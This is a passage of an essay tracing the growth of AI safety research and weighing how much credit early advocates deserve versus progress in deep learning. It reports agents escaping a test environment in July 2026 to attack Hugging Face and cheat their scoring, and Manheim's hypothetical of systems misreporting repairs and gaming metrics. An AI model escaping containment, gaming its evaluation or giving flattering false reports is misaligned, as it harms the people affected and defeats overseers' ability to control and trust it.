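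ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, too late to have inspired more than perhaps one of those 23 groups. GPT-3 may well have inspired some of them, but funding was also unusually easy to get in 2022, and several founders had already worked on safety for years. The list may also overstate the increase, since small groups that started earlier and then closed are easy to leave out.

ChatGPT's effect is clearest in the number of papers, which jumped in 2024. Conference papers appear months after the research, so a response to ChatGPT would be expected around then. Safety researchers had often had to build toy worlds in which an agent could misbehave, but ChatGPT let anyone study a capable system that misbehaved in public. OpenAI had trained it with a later version of the method that Christiano and colleagues had used to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, so work meant to make AI safer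 had helped to make the product that brought many others into the field.

### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told The New York Times that he had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even further, but no longer did. One reason was how much knowledge the new language models held with far fewer connections than a human brain has. Another was that digital systems can share what they learn in a way people cannot. If a thousand copies of a model are each trained on different data, all of them can have the results at once.

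Hinton had already been pessimistic about control when he spoke to Bostrom in 2015. What changed was how soon he thought it would matter.

In the same months, Yoshua Bengio's worry grew well beyond the mild concern that Krueger remembered from years earlier. In March 2023 he signed FLI's letter calling for a pause in advanced AI development. In July he told a US Senate committee that he and other leading researchers, who had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, now believed it might take only years or a few decades. He was especially worried about the short end of that range because nobody yet knew how to make such systems safe, and governments would need time to prepare.

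On 30 May both men signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed it too. It was far blunter than the 2015 open letter. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. TVW reports that he still considers the danger of an AI takeover overblown and worries more about a few companies controlling AI.

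### Governments, and the incidents of 2026

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Britain and the United States set up AI safety institutes around the same time, and the summit led to a regular international report on AI safety. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026). McAleese's 2025 list has 75 people at the British institute, 50 at the European Union's AI Office and 10 at the American centre. About an eighth of the people on his list work at a kind of institution that did not exist three years earlier.

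According to Insider.gr's Greek summary of a Bloomberg article, people who feared catastrophe seemed to be losing the argument for most of the two years before the summer of 2026, as interest turned to AI's economic effects. But the field kept growing, and both the number of safety papers and Coefficient Giving's commitments doubled between 2024 and 2025.

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, mainly to learn how the test scored them and how to cheat it, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report drawing on an investigation by METR and Redwood Research. On 12 September Dario Amodei, by then head of Anthropic, called for slower development, and Altman agreed.

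Employees of AI companies were growing alarmed too. That year more than 1,100 of them signed a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". McAleese had counted about as many people in the whole AI safety field in 2025, although most of the signatories may not have worked on safety. They had more to lose than most people who signed the 2015 letter, because their own employers were setting the pace in question.

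How far the wider profession agrees is less clear. Playtech's Romanian article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that nearly 40% of 103 AI researchers polled in early October wanted the most advanced systems slowed down, while almost half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. The sample was small, and the poll was taken at the height of the publicity.

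The incidents cannot explain most of the growth in the table. Coefficient Giving had doubled its commitments the year before, and most of the papers accepted in 2026 were finished before July. If the attack on Hugging Face drew people into safety research, the effect will appear in the figures for 2027.

### What a growth curve can show about causes

ChatGPT came out too late to have created the groups that started in 2021, just as *Superintelligence* came out too late to have filled the hall in Beijing in 2013. It is much harder to tell from dates what did cause a change, because several things usually happened at once. In 2022 alone, language models improved, a large new funder appeared and vanished, and ChatGPT came out.

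A growth curve also doesn't show whether an early event gave the field a head start. If the number of researchers grows by 31% a year and the 2014–15 events brought that growth forward by two years, the field would be 1.31², or about 1.7, times as large at every later date as it would otherwise have been, but the curve would have the same shape.

In 2019, five of the nine safety papers at the three conferences had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers whose full text was available did, or 16%. The 2019 sample is small, and the search missed perhaps a tenth of the links, but the decline is clear enough. Most of the recent papers come from people whom the safety movement's organisations and donors neither employ nor pay. Some of these people may still have chosen their topics because of earlier work by people who were in Puerto Rico, which affiliations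 and acknowledgements would not reveal.

The reasons funders give are the other source of evidence. Coefficient Giving attributes its new urgency to rapid progress in AI, the rise of programs that write software largely on their own, the AI companies' revenue and the prospect of more donors. It doesn't mention anything from 2014 or 2015, but it does credit colleagues who had worked on these problems for many years before the rest of the world caught up. Their earlier work helps explain why Coefficient Giving had people who knew where to spend a billion dollars in 2026, even if progress in AI was the reason it wanted to spend that much.

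## Would progress in deep learning have drawn the same attention?

The progress in AI that Coefficient Giving cites would very probably have happened without *Superintelligence* or the Puerto Rico conference. It is much less certain that anyone would have responded by studying how people might lose control of AI.

The answer depends largely on the kind of attention. Better AI was bound to make workers worry about their jobs and companies take care that, for example, their chatbots didn't insult customers. But people can have these concerns without ever asking whether they could switch off a more capable system, so research on systems that people might be unable to correct needs a separate explanation.

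### The case that it would

Concern about AI had several sources before July 2014. The 2009 panel had discussed loss of control, and Russell had spoken to a full hall in Beijing. Newspaper coverage was changing too. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) examined over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots, taken from more than three million articles that *The New York Times* published between 1986 and mid-2016. Three paid workers read each paragraph, rated how optimistic it was about AI, and marked any specific hopes and fears, including the fear of losing control.

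The share of articles discussing AI rose sharply from late 2009, almost five years before *Superintelligence* was published. The share of AI articles that mentioned loss of control was also more than three times as large in recent years as in the 1980s, though some of that increase may have come after the book. This figure is uncertain because it rests on 231 mentions in thirty years, and one worker's vote was enough to count a mention. When Fast and Horvitz checked the same rule on fears about military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs it picked out did not express that fear.

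Fast and Horvitz consider the cause of the rise in coverage unclear, but note that it followed a revival of neural networks and a front-page story about the 2009 panel, which Horvitz co-chaired. That story is some evidence for both sides. It shows that concern about AI could reach the front page long before Bostrom's book, but it reported on a meeting of eminent scientists, much like the later one in Puerto Rico, rather than a new AI system.

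The idea of dangerous machines was also familiar to almost everyone. Fast and Horvitz could explain their category to readers by naming Skynet, the computer network that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. But the films had been around since the 1980s and had led no more than a handful of people into safety research, and Russell thought science fiction had made the subject harder to take seriously. Familiarity cannot explain why attention grew when it did, but it does mean that people alarmed by a new system would already have known the idea that it might escape human control.

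Language models then persuaded researchers who had not been moved by arguments. Hinton and Bengio had known the arguments for years, but both attributed their change of mind in 2023 to what the new systems could do. If the systems were enough to persuade two of the founders of deep learning, they might also have persuaded others who had never heard of the Puerto Rico conference.

But a researcher who sees a chatbot misbehave can simply fix the misbehaviour. To start studying loss of control, she also has to think that the fault will become more dangerous as systems improve and that fixing each case as it turns up will not be enough. Bostrom argued for both of these claims, which seeing a faulty product does not establish.

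Sufficiently capable systems might eventually have drawn the same attention. When OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and attacked another company, people could see a problem of control without knowing the orthogonality thesis. But if the field had needed an event like that to start, the attention would have come about ten years later than it did.

### The case that it would not

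Between AlexNet's victory in 2012 and the end of 2022, deep learning went from labelling photographs to writing passable prose. If progress were enough to alarm people, it should have alarmed the researchers producing it, but for most of that decade the best-known of them worked on things other than AI safety. According to *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights*, only 39% of the nearly 100 AI researchers Vael Gates interviewed had heard of AI alignment.

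In surveys, the rest of the profession appears less indifferent. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) covers 524 researchers who had published at the top machine learning conferences, and a strong majority thought AI safety research should be a priority. The AI Impacts surveys also found growing support before ChatGPT. However, it is easy to say in a survey that somebody should do more safety research, and very few papers at the leading conferences were about safety at the time.

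A defender of the deep learning explanation can reply that a program that sorts photographs or plays *Pong* does not look like a rival to its makers, whereas one that answers questions in fluent English might. On this view, the leaders of the field had little reason to worry before 2022, and some reacted promptly once they had one. This view fits Hinton's explanation well, and it also implies that without the early advocates, most safety research would have begun around 2023, with no existing methods and almost no trained researchers.

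Funders give the events more credit than researchers do. Karnofsky, explaining his change of mind, puts the book's reception and the conference first. In a review of 2023, Open Philanthropy claimed that its early commitment to AI safety had contributed to wider awareness of the risks and to the first steps to reduce them. The claim needs some checking, because Open Philanthropy has an incentive to credit its own funding.

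Language models had alarmed Hinton and Bengio, but existing organisations wrote the public statements and collected the signatures. FLI published the letter calling for a pause, and the Center for AI Safety, an Open Philanthropy grantee, organised the 2023 statement on extinction. Hinton could still have left Google and spoken to a newspaper without them, but it is harder to say who else would have had a joint statement ready within six months of ChatGPT's release.

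The early advocates may also have shaped what the field studies. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes the community that formed around these ideas and spread into technology companies, universities and policy organisations, where its members still influence debate about AI. It begins with an imaginary computer science student who looks for people interested in the ethics of her subject, joins a student society and starts reading books like *Superintelligence*. She might well have been interested in AI anyway, but the society and its reading list helped determine which of AI's dangers she would think about first.

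Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the technical agenda to the same sources. They link Bostrom's paperclip example to research on side effects, and his worry about supervising a superintelligence to research on overseeing systems that people cannot fully check. This account is a little too simple, since Amodei and colleagues justified work on both problems without relying on Bostrom's extreme scenarios.

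The mix of recent papers suggests that the early advocates made the most difference to research on how to use a model safely even if it is working against its operators. Hardly any papers cover this subject. No customer requests such research, and before 2026 a company had little reason to pay for it unless someone on its staff already took the possibility seriously. Companies that sell chatbots would have wanted most of the work on following instructions and building safeguards anyway.

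### Manheim's world without early advocates

In October 2025 David Manheim, who researches catastrophic risks, wrote a short alternate history in which nobody had taken the dangers of advanced AI seriously. He was answering people who blame Yudkowsky and effective altruists for starting the race to build AI by getting the founders of today's companies excited about it. These critics tend to assume that without Yudkowsky and effective altruists, AI would have arrived later and safety would still have received attention, but Manheim doubted that safety would have.

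In his story, Yudkowsky never talks to Bostrom, Hassabis or Altman. Hinton and Russell never become worried, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do not exist. AlexNet still succeeds, but investment grows more slowly. Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese laboratories develop language models from their translation work and sell them as a dull part of cloud computing. Nobody calls the models general or intelligent. In 2025 the models take over much of the world's back-office work without years of preceding hype.

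AI systems fail in ways that any reader of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* would recognise. A telecoms company rewards its customer service system for closing complaints quickly, and the system learns to tell customers that an engineer has already visited and found no fault. Another system, which supervises a fleet of warehouse robots, learns to put off repairs until just after each reporting period ends, so the quarter's results look excellent and the next month's are bad. Companies respond by adding monitoring screens, and vendors sell "variance control" because nobody is asking for safety.

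A few laboratories eventually pay for research on why systems pursue the wrong objective, because these failures cost money. But by 2027 computing is cheap enough to build very large models. Investment surges, the models become far more capable than anyone outside the laboratories realizes, and people hand over control of most of their infrastructure before they see a reason not to.

So even in Manheim's story, deep learning gets part of the credit. Better systems lead to failures, which lead to some research on badly specified objectives. But the research comes late, there is little of it, and people think of it as quality control.

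One commenter expected a world without Yudkowsky, Bostrom or any direct replacement to look much like the real one by 2025, with AI perhaps six months to a year behind. The commenter pointed out that thinking machines were already a standard topic in introductory philosophy classes and that the chess computer Deep Blue had been a major cultural event. Writers such as Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec were already projecting when computers would overtake people. Yudkowsky had introduced founders to funders, but many others were looking for similar opportunities, so he probably only made things happen slightly sooner.

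Manheim replied that people who argue this way do not take counterfactuals seriously, because they treat technology as if its path were fixed. He asked whether Microsoft and Facebook, with the goals and incentives they had, would have concentrated on language models. He noted that solar power had languished for a couple of decades even though the technology was accessible. He also thought the commenter was assuming that technologists pay attention to risk by default, and that they would have adopted ideas that took a decade of theory and debate to develop even if that debate had never happened.

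The solar comparison is not very persuasive, since solar panels were too expensive for most uses, while language models began to make money soon after they worked well. Manheim has a stronger argument about the ideas, because most of the commenter's examples show that people expected intelligent machines, not that they expected trouble controlling them. The commenter had also conceded the point that matters most for AI safety, that there would be less attention to doom and less alignment work in the other world, though the two disagree about how much less.

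A second commenter suggested that AI safety might have arisen another way. A company selling artificial companions might have scaled up its models, some users would have come to harm, and politicians would have started asking how to give a machine human values. The commenter thought this unlikely, because the troubling behaviour of Meta's chatbots had not in fact led to much effort of that kind. Manheim replied that engineers solve problems without a philosophical theory all the time. They would have treated each failure as a higher error rate, patched it and added a test. He said some intelligent people still think about language models this way after years of hearing arguments about where the technology is heading.

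Manheim says that his story is not evidence. A constructed history can show that a sequence of events is coherent, which is enough to refute the claim that safety research was inevitable. It cannot show that the sequence was likely, because the author chooses every step, and each added step makes the whole story less probable. Such a history can also make assumptions easier to find. In Manheim's story, people ignore the danger largely because he assumes from the start that nobody takes general AI seriously, so he put their indifference into the story rather than deriving it.

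His world also lacks far more than a book, a conference, a letter and some grants. DeepMind, MIRI and FHI all existed before July 2014, and Russell was already giving talks about the danger. A world missing only the 2014–15 events would still have all of them, so it would be closer to the real one than either Manheim's or the commenter's. Somebody in it would have been ready to explain what the first alarming language models meant.

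### What people say drew them in

Another way to separate the explanations is to ask people why they came. Open Philanthropy did this between September and November 2020, when it surveyed people who worked, or might work, on problems affecting the very long-term future. The 217 respondents, described in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (Rose, 2021), included technical AI researchers and people in AI policy, but also many who worked on other policy questions, studied priorities in general or built up the effective altruism community. They are not a sample of AI safety researchers, though AI was a large part of their concerns.

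The survey began with open questions. Respondents listed anything since their early teens that had increased the good they expected to do, compared with siblings or classmates of similar ability. They then picked the four most important items. Later they rated how much each item on a list of 34 organisations, authors' works and discussion groups had helped or hindered them.

Rose reports that seven items did well on nearly every measure: 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university groups, FHI, and the works of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the philosopher Peter Singer. Bostrom also directed FHI, so two of the seven are connected to him. This is fairly good evidence that his ideas mattered to people in the community, although "works" covers everything he wrote, not just *Superintelligence*.

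Few people first met these ideas through the book. Open Philanthropy found that about a quarter of respondents first met them through a friend, partner or relative. Around 4% did so in a class at school or university, and even fewer through Bostrom's work, which surprised Rose. Some had read a long post about superintelligence, based on Bostrom and Kurzweil, on the popular blog *Wait But Why*. So the book probably reached more people than the figure suggests, through readers who passed the argument on. The median year of first contact was 2015, which is consistent with the book having an influence but also with the rise of deep learning.

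The survey has a serious defect for comparing the two, because all 34 items on its list came from effective altruism and neighbouring communities and none covered progress in AI. Respondents who took up the subject after watching DeepMind's systems improve could say so only in the open answers. Respondents made 867 entries there for their most important influences, and Open Philanthropy reported that 45–50% clearly related to the same communities. The rest were extremely varied, from an altruistic temperament to a supportive family. Rose found no widely shared influence missing from the list, but was looking for missing parts of the community, not technical milestones.

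Open Philanthropy's choice of respondents matters even more, because it invited people whom its staff and advisers knew and thought promising. An engineer who became worried about AI at work in 2019 and never met anyone from effective altruism was unlikely to be invited. Open Philanthropy drew its sample from the network whose influence it was trying to measure, so the network was bound to look important. Most of the influences respondents reported also date from 2015 to 2018, so the survey cannot compare the years before the book with those after it.

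Respondents may also misremember what influenced them. Of 50 respondents whom Rose examined closely, about a fifth named an organisation or work among their most important influences, then ranked something else above it when they saw the list. Open Philanthropy also warned that people may remember their younger selves as more sympathetic to their present beliefs than they were. It is much harder for people to say what would have happened without a particular book than to say what they read.

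Other accounts of how people entered the field have similar limits. The nonprofit Nonlinear interviewed safety researchers about their paths and found that all had studied a scientific or technical subject, most often computer science or mathematics. Deep learning was attracting students from the same subjects. But Nonlinear did not choose its interviewees at random, and its interviews left out people who had tried to enter the field and given up.

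A better survey would choose its respondents from the papers' authors. Most of the papers now come from authors with no visible link to a safety organisation or funder, and these authors are the most likely to have entered the field because of language models alone. Someone could ask them when they first thought about the subject, what they had read by then, and whether loss of control is their reason for doing the work.

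### Companies and countries with less early contact

Companies with similar deep learning systems did not develop similar concerns about advanced AI, which suggests that technical progress alone was not enough. DeepMind and OpenAI both had founders who were worried about advanced AI. Facebook spent heavily on research and hired Yann LeCun, one of the founders of deep learning, to lead its laboratory, but he remained unconvinced of the danger. Manheim sees a tremendous difference between companies that started out worried and those that did not.

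This comparison suggests that progress in deep learning was not enough by itself, but it is only limited evidence that the 2014–15 events made the difference. DeepMind's founders were thinking about the danger years before *Superintelligence*, so their company shows the effect of earlier contact with the arguments. Worried people also choose to start or join companies that share their worry. Facebook's different attitude may be due mainly to LeCun, who knew the arguments and had signed the open letter, so in his case contact with the arguments was not enough either.

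Google Brain is the closest example of a company group taking up safety on its own. Its founders were not motivated by fear of AI, and three of its researchers co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. However, one of them, Dario Amodei, had already reviewed proposals for FLI. By 2016, it was already difficult to find safety research at a leading laboratory that did not involve someone connected to the events.

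Countries are harder to compare. Britain and the United States set up the first AI safety institutes, and FHI, CSER, MIRI and FLI had been based there. But DeepMind is in London and OpenAI is in San Francisco, so the presence of either the earliest advocates or the most advanced systems could explain why those governments moved first.

China would be a more useful test, since it has strong AI companies and had far less contact with the early English-speaking safety community. The Emerging Technology Observatory's counts of safety papers by country don't answer the question, because its broad definition of safety includes much work that would make sense to someone who had never considered that people might lose control of AI. A count by country of papers on misalignment alone would be more informative.

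### Fairness research

Fairness researchers study whether AI systems treat people justly, for instance whether a program that helps to approve loans or assess suspects is biased against a racial group. Their field grew in the same years as AI safety, without depending on Bostrom. Fast and Horvitz note that by 2016 critics were already arguing that some algorithms amounted to illegal racial profiling. Roytburg and Miller trace this research tradition to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology.

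They also measured how large the two fields had become. From 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, they selected those containing at least one term from a list of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to check that each paper belonged. Of the 6,442 that remained, 2,874 contained only safety terms, 2,959 contained only ethics terms and 609 contained both. The ethics group covers accountability and transparency as well as fairness. The counts exclude 2025 papers from two of the largest conferences and all papers from before 2020.

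A field as large as AI safety therefore developed around the same technology, but from different intellectual origins. This supports the view that deep learning would have led researchers to study the harms of AI without *Superintelligence*. It also shows how different that research could have been. When a system behaves badly, a safety researcher is likely to suspect that its designers misspecified the objective. An ethics researcher is more likely to ask whose interests the objective serves and whether the system is repeating an injustice in its data. Someone can spend a career on those questions without considering whether the system would resist being switched off.

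People also don't move easily between AI safety and AI ethics. Roytburg and Miller examined co-authorship among researchers with at least two papers in their collection, and report that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one field. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. Since the overall share is higher than both, the three calculations probably don't all treat authors who work in both fields the same way. The separation is also partly due to the method, because keywords sort papers by vocabulary, and two people may study the same fault under different names. Still, the separation was much stronger than when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels at random.

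Few people connect the two fields. About 5% of the papers account for more than 85% of the links between them, and when Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations that stayed within one field rose to 90.7%. Some of the distance comes from a substantive dispute, as many ethics researchers argue that talk of extinction draws money and talent away from people whom AI is already harming. Without early safety advocates, the researchers who first examined language models might have been actively unsympathetic to studying loss of control.

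Progress in deep learning was not the only reason fairness drew attention. Fairness also had advocates and specialist conferences, and investigative journalists had exposed particular cases of bias. People could say that an algorithm had wronged them and complain under laws against discrimination. In 2016, however, nobody had yet lost control of a powerful AI system. A danger that has not yet harmed anyone is much harder to notice, so attention to it probably depends more on people who warn about it in advance.

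Public opinion follows the same pattern. In a 2014 article that Fast and Horvitz quote, *The New York Times* reported that recent advances had made scientists worry that AI might replace workers, change warfare and make surveillance easier. The article's examples did not include losing control of AI. Ten years later, when people had been using ChatGPT for over a year, *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) found that most still worried more about concrete matters such as jobs than about threats to human existence.

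### Deep learning also helped the book and the conference

The two explanations overlap, because deep learning was partly responsible for the success of the events. The *Newsnight* discussion with Bostrom, the open letter and Tallinn's talk in San Juan all drew on recent advances in AI. If progress had still been as slow as in 2009, fewer people would have bought the book and fewer would have spent a January weekend discussing it.

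When two causes work together in this way, nobody can divide the result between them into shares that add up to 100%. Suppose, using invented numbers, that rapid progress multiplies the size of the field by five and the events multiply it by two.

| | Without the events | With the events |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress in AI | 10 researchers | 20 researchers |
| Rapid progress in AI | 50 researchers | 100 researchers |

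Starting from the 100 researchers in the last cell, removing the events loses 50 and removing rapid progress loses 80. Supporters of the events could therefore claim half the field and supporters of deep learning four-fifths of it. Both claims would be true, because 40 of the researchers needed both and are counted in each.

Two earlier cases roughly show what happened when one cause was present without the other. In 2009, eminent AI researchers met to discuss loss of control while progress was slow, and little came of it. From late 2012 to mid-2014, deep learning advanced quickly without the book or the conference, and at the end of that period hardly anyone worked full-time on alignment. Neither case is a fair test, since the 2009 panel set out to reassure the public and the second period lasted less than two years. But both fit the idea that each cause had more effect when the other was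 present.

The same overlap makes it hard to interpret differences between researchers. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* notes that researchers with five years of experience or less tended to be more sympathetic to alignment research. This might be because they had known only the years of rapid progress, but they had also been students when safety groups were recruiting at universities and a career in the subject had become possible.

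Measuring the counterfactual impact of the events would mean removing them while leaving progress in AI unchanged. That may be impossible even in principle, because the events may have affected that progress. The book may have influenced the founding of OpenAI, which built ChatGPT, and Christiano, who held an FLI grant, helped develop the training method behind it. If the events made any of this happen sooner, then without them the language models that persuaded Hinton and Bengio, and that were supposed to draw the same attention anyway, might have come later. Manheim's first commenter puts the delay at no more than a year even if Bostrom and Yudkowsky had never written anything, while Manheim imagines several years. Neither supports their estimate with a calculation.

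## Estimating how much growth the events caused

A calculation cannot supply the missing evidence about how long AI safety would have taken to grow without the 2014–15 events, but it can show what any given guess implies. The simplest version makes two assumptions: the field grows at a constant rate g a year, and without the events it would have grown at the same rate but run d years behind. The events then account for this share of its size:

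share = 1 − (1 + g)^(−d)

If the field grows 25% a year, it was 80% as large last year as it is now, so a one-year head start accounts for 20% of its current size. A two-year head start accounts for 36%, and a four-year head start for 59%. The 25% is an assumption, slightly below the estimates of 27% and 31% a year for technical researchers.

The formula does not depend on the date, so a two-year head start accounts for 36% of the field in 2018, in 2026 and in any later year. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, made a similar assumption in one of his models of work on AI risk. In that model, a 1% increase in the total work done on a problem kept the total 1% higher from then on, because past work attracted the people who did the next work. He thought this assumption was probably unrealistic. It fails if people start joining the field for reasons unrelated to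 earlier researchers.

### Adding a catch-up after ChatGPT

ChatGPT gave many people such a reason. Without the events, the field would have been smaller in late 2022, but the same product could still have drawn people in and closed much of the gap. The worked example below adds this catch-up. All four of its inputs are assumptions:

- **Size:** the field had 100 technical researchers in 2022, which is Todd's rough estimate.
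- **Growth:** it grew by 25% a year throughout.
- **Delay:** without the events it would have been two years behind until the end of 2022. This is a guess, like the guess that Open Philanthropy would have entered the field a year or two later.
- **Catch-up:** by 2026, newcomers would have closed three-quarters of the gap.

| Year | Researchers with the events | Researchers without them | Difference |
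|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 33 | 21 | 12 |
| 2018 | 41 | 26 | 15 |
| 2019 | 51 | 33 | 18 |
| 2020 | 64 | 41 | 23 |
| 2021 | 80 | 51 | 29 |
| 2022 | 100 | 64 | 36 |
| 2026 | 244 | 222 | 22 |

By 2026 the events account for only 9% of the field. But the differences from 2017 to 2022 add up to 133 extra researcher-years of work, which still count even if the field would later have grown to nearly the same size without the events. With McAleese's higher figure of 277 researchers in 2022, the same assumptions give about 370 extra researcher-years and the same percentages.

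The next table changes one assumption at a time and keeps the size in 2022 at 100.

| Assumption changed | Share of the field in 2026 | Extra researcher-years, 2017–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 133 |
| Delay of one year | 5% | 74 |
| Delay of four years | 15% | 218 |
| Growth of 15% a year | 6% | 106 |
| Growth of 40% a year | 12% | 149 |
| No catch-up | 36% | 133 |
| Complete catch-up | 0% | 133 |

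The catch-up matters most for the size of the field today, and the delay matters most for the amount of early work. The growth rate matters least, but it is the only one of the three that anyone has tried to measure, so better counts of researchers would do little to settle the argument. Finding out why people joined after 2022 would help more, because those who came only because of language models would have come anyway. Most researchers who have recently published safety papers have no visible link to the early organisations, which is some reason to expect a large catch-up.

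The events might also have changed the field's growth rate instead of making the same growth happen earlier. Suppose the field would have grown by 20% a year without them and grew by 25% with them, starting from the same size in 2015. Without the events, it would be 36% smaller in 2026. A two-year delay with no catch-up would produce the same gap, but with different growth rates the gap keeps widening. Movement-building could have this effect if each new researcher recruited others faster than before. The available counts are much too rough to distinguish a faster growth rate from an earlier start.

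### Dividing the credit

If the head start was two years, it may not be possible to divide that time among the book, the conference and its letter, and Musk's money. Courts face a similar problem when several people contribute to one injury. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's act. When several acts were each necessary, each meets this test, and English and American courts commonly hold each person liable for the whole harm.

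If losing any one of the book, the conference or the money would have eliminated the entire two-year head start, then Bostrom, FLI and Musk can each claim all 24 months. Each claim is correct on its own, but together they add up to 72 months, three times the actual gain.

The test can also give none of the causes any credit. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives the example of Newton and Leibniz, who invented calculus at roughly the same time. If either had never lived, the other would still have invented it, so each has a counterfactual impact of zero. Karnofsky's change of mind could be similar. If the reception of *Superintelligence* and the reports from Puerto Rico would each have persuaded him alone, neither passes the test, even though he did change his mind.

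The Shapley value avoids both results. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) defines it by placing the participants in a random order, with every order equally likely. Each participant gets credit for what it adds to those before it, and its Shapley value is the average of that credit over all the orders. The shares always add up to the total.

For example, suppose either the book or the conference alone would have brought the field forward by 6 months. The grants alone would have done nothing, because hardly anyone would have known what to apply for. The book and the conference together would have brought the field forward by 18 months, the conference and the grants by 12, the book and the grants by 6, and all three by 24. These numbers are invented, but the way each cause depends on the others is plausible.

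| Order in which the causes arrive | Book | Conference and letter | Grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book, conference, grants | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Book, grants, conference | 6 | 18 | 0 |
| Conference, book, grants | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Conference, grants, book | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Grants, book, conference | 6 | 18 | 0 |
| Grants, conference, book | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| **Average: the Shapley value** | **9** | **12** | **3** |
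| Months lost if only this cause were missing | 12 | 18 | 6 |

The Shapley values add up to 24 months, while the losses in the last row add up to 36. The events happened in only one order, with the book first and the grants last, but averaging over hypothetical orders keeps an event from gaining or losing credit merely because of when it happened.

The result still depends on how someone groups the causes. If the book, the conference and the grants were all necessary, each would get a third of the credit. Counting the letter as a fourth necessary cause would reduce the book's share to a quarter, even though the history is the same. Sempere found the same effect when he split an imaginary government into ten departments.

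Shapley's method gives a stranger result when one contributor could have replaced another. In one of his examples, a pair of gloves is worth a dollar and a single glove is worth nothing. If one person has a left glove and two people each have a right glove, the owner of the left glove gets about 67 cents and the other two get about 17 cents each. Now suppose the conference is the left glove, and Musk and another rich donor were each ready to pay for the whole grant programme. Musk would get a sixth of the credit for paying, and the other donor would get a sixth for having been willing to pay. That may be fair to two equally generous people, but it is an odd account of what caused the field to grow, because the second donor gave nothing.

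The Shapley value can also split credit between the events and deep learning. In the invented example of a field that grew from 10 researchers to 100, 10 of the 90 extra researchers would have joined because of the events alone, 40 because of rapid progress in AI alone, and 40 only because of both. The method divides credit for the last group equally, so the events get credit for 30 researchers and AI progress for 60. This makes the shares add up to 90, but the equal split is a rule about fairness, and no evidence about those 40 people could show that it was wrong.

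Shares of credit are also a poor guide to decisions. A donor who joins a project that would have succeeded anyway gets a share of the credit but achieves nothing. Someone deciding whether to pay for another conference needs to know what it would add to existing conferences and grants. Estimating the combined effect of the 2014–15 events doesn't require dividing credit either, only imagining what would have happened without any of them.

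### What an early researcher-year is worth

The worked example treats a year of research in 2017 as equal to one in 2026. In July 2014, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave several reasons to expect a large difference in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, some favouring earlier work and others later work.

People predict the distant future poorly. Someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safe may later learn that another danger was greater, that policy mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done when he was writing could be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. Direct work may therefore be most valuable late, when people understand the problem better.

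Work that helps a field grow pays best early, because the people it brings in can recruit others. Ord thought an early hour of movement-building could well produce a hundred hours of later work. He also put early efforts to grow or to correct a movement's direction at perhaps ten times the value of later ones. These were illustrations and not measurements, but they have a striking consequence. If early direct work is worth 0.1 of a later year and early growth work is worth 10, early researchers need to spend only about 9% of their time on growth for their average year to match a later one:

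0.09 × 10 + 0.91 × 0.1 ≈ 1

Research can itself help a field grow. Ord allowed that a risk might need some early research to earn the academic credibility that attracts mainstream researchers. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* did largely this two years later. By this reasoning, much of the early papers' value would come from drawing their readers into the field.

But the benefit of early growth is lost if the field would have reached the same size later anyway. If an early recruiter brings in ten people who would have joined a few years later because of language models, the recruiter has gained little beyond the work those people do in the meantime. Ord made the related point that movements often grow quickly and then plateau once they have reached most of the people who are naturally interested, after which an early start makes little difference to their size. He also warned that very fast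 growth could change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

Ord's other reason to start early was that some research has to happen in stages, just as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. He was least sure about this reason because the examples he knew from business took a couple of years at most. A longer example has since come from AI safety, where five years passed between Christiano and colleagues' simulated backflip and the release of ChatGPT, which used a later version of their training method. Adding researchers in 2022 could not have replaced all of that time.

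Cotton-Barratt, who won one of FLI's grants, accepted most of Ord's argument but thought it undervalued early direct work. Nobody knew when advanced AI would arrive, and only people already working could prepare for an early arrival, while many would have time to prepare for a late one. He also assumed that the chance of solving a problem of unknown difficulty rises with the logarithm of the effort. Going from 10 to 20 researcher-years would then help as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

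His direct-value model compares extra work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with extra work aimed at AI arriving in the 50 years after that. It multiplies three ratios, for which he used the median guesses of colleagues at FHI:

- **Likelihood, 0.22:** they thought early arrival was about a fifth as likely as late arrival.
- **Foresight, 1.5:** people could see more clearly what would be useful if AI came soon.
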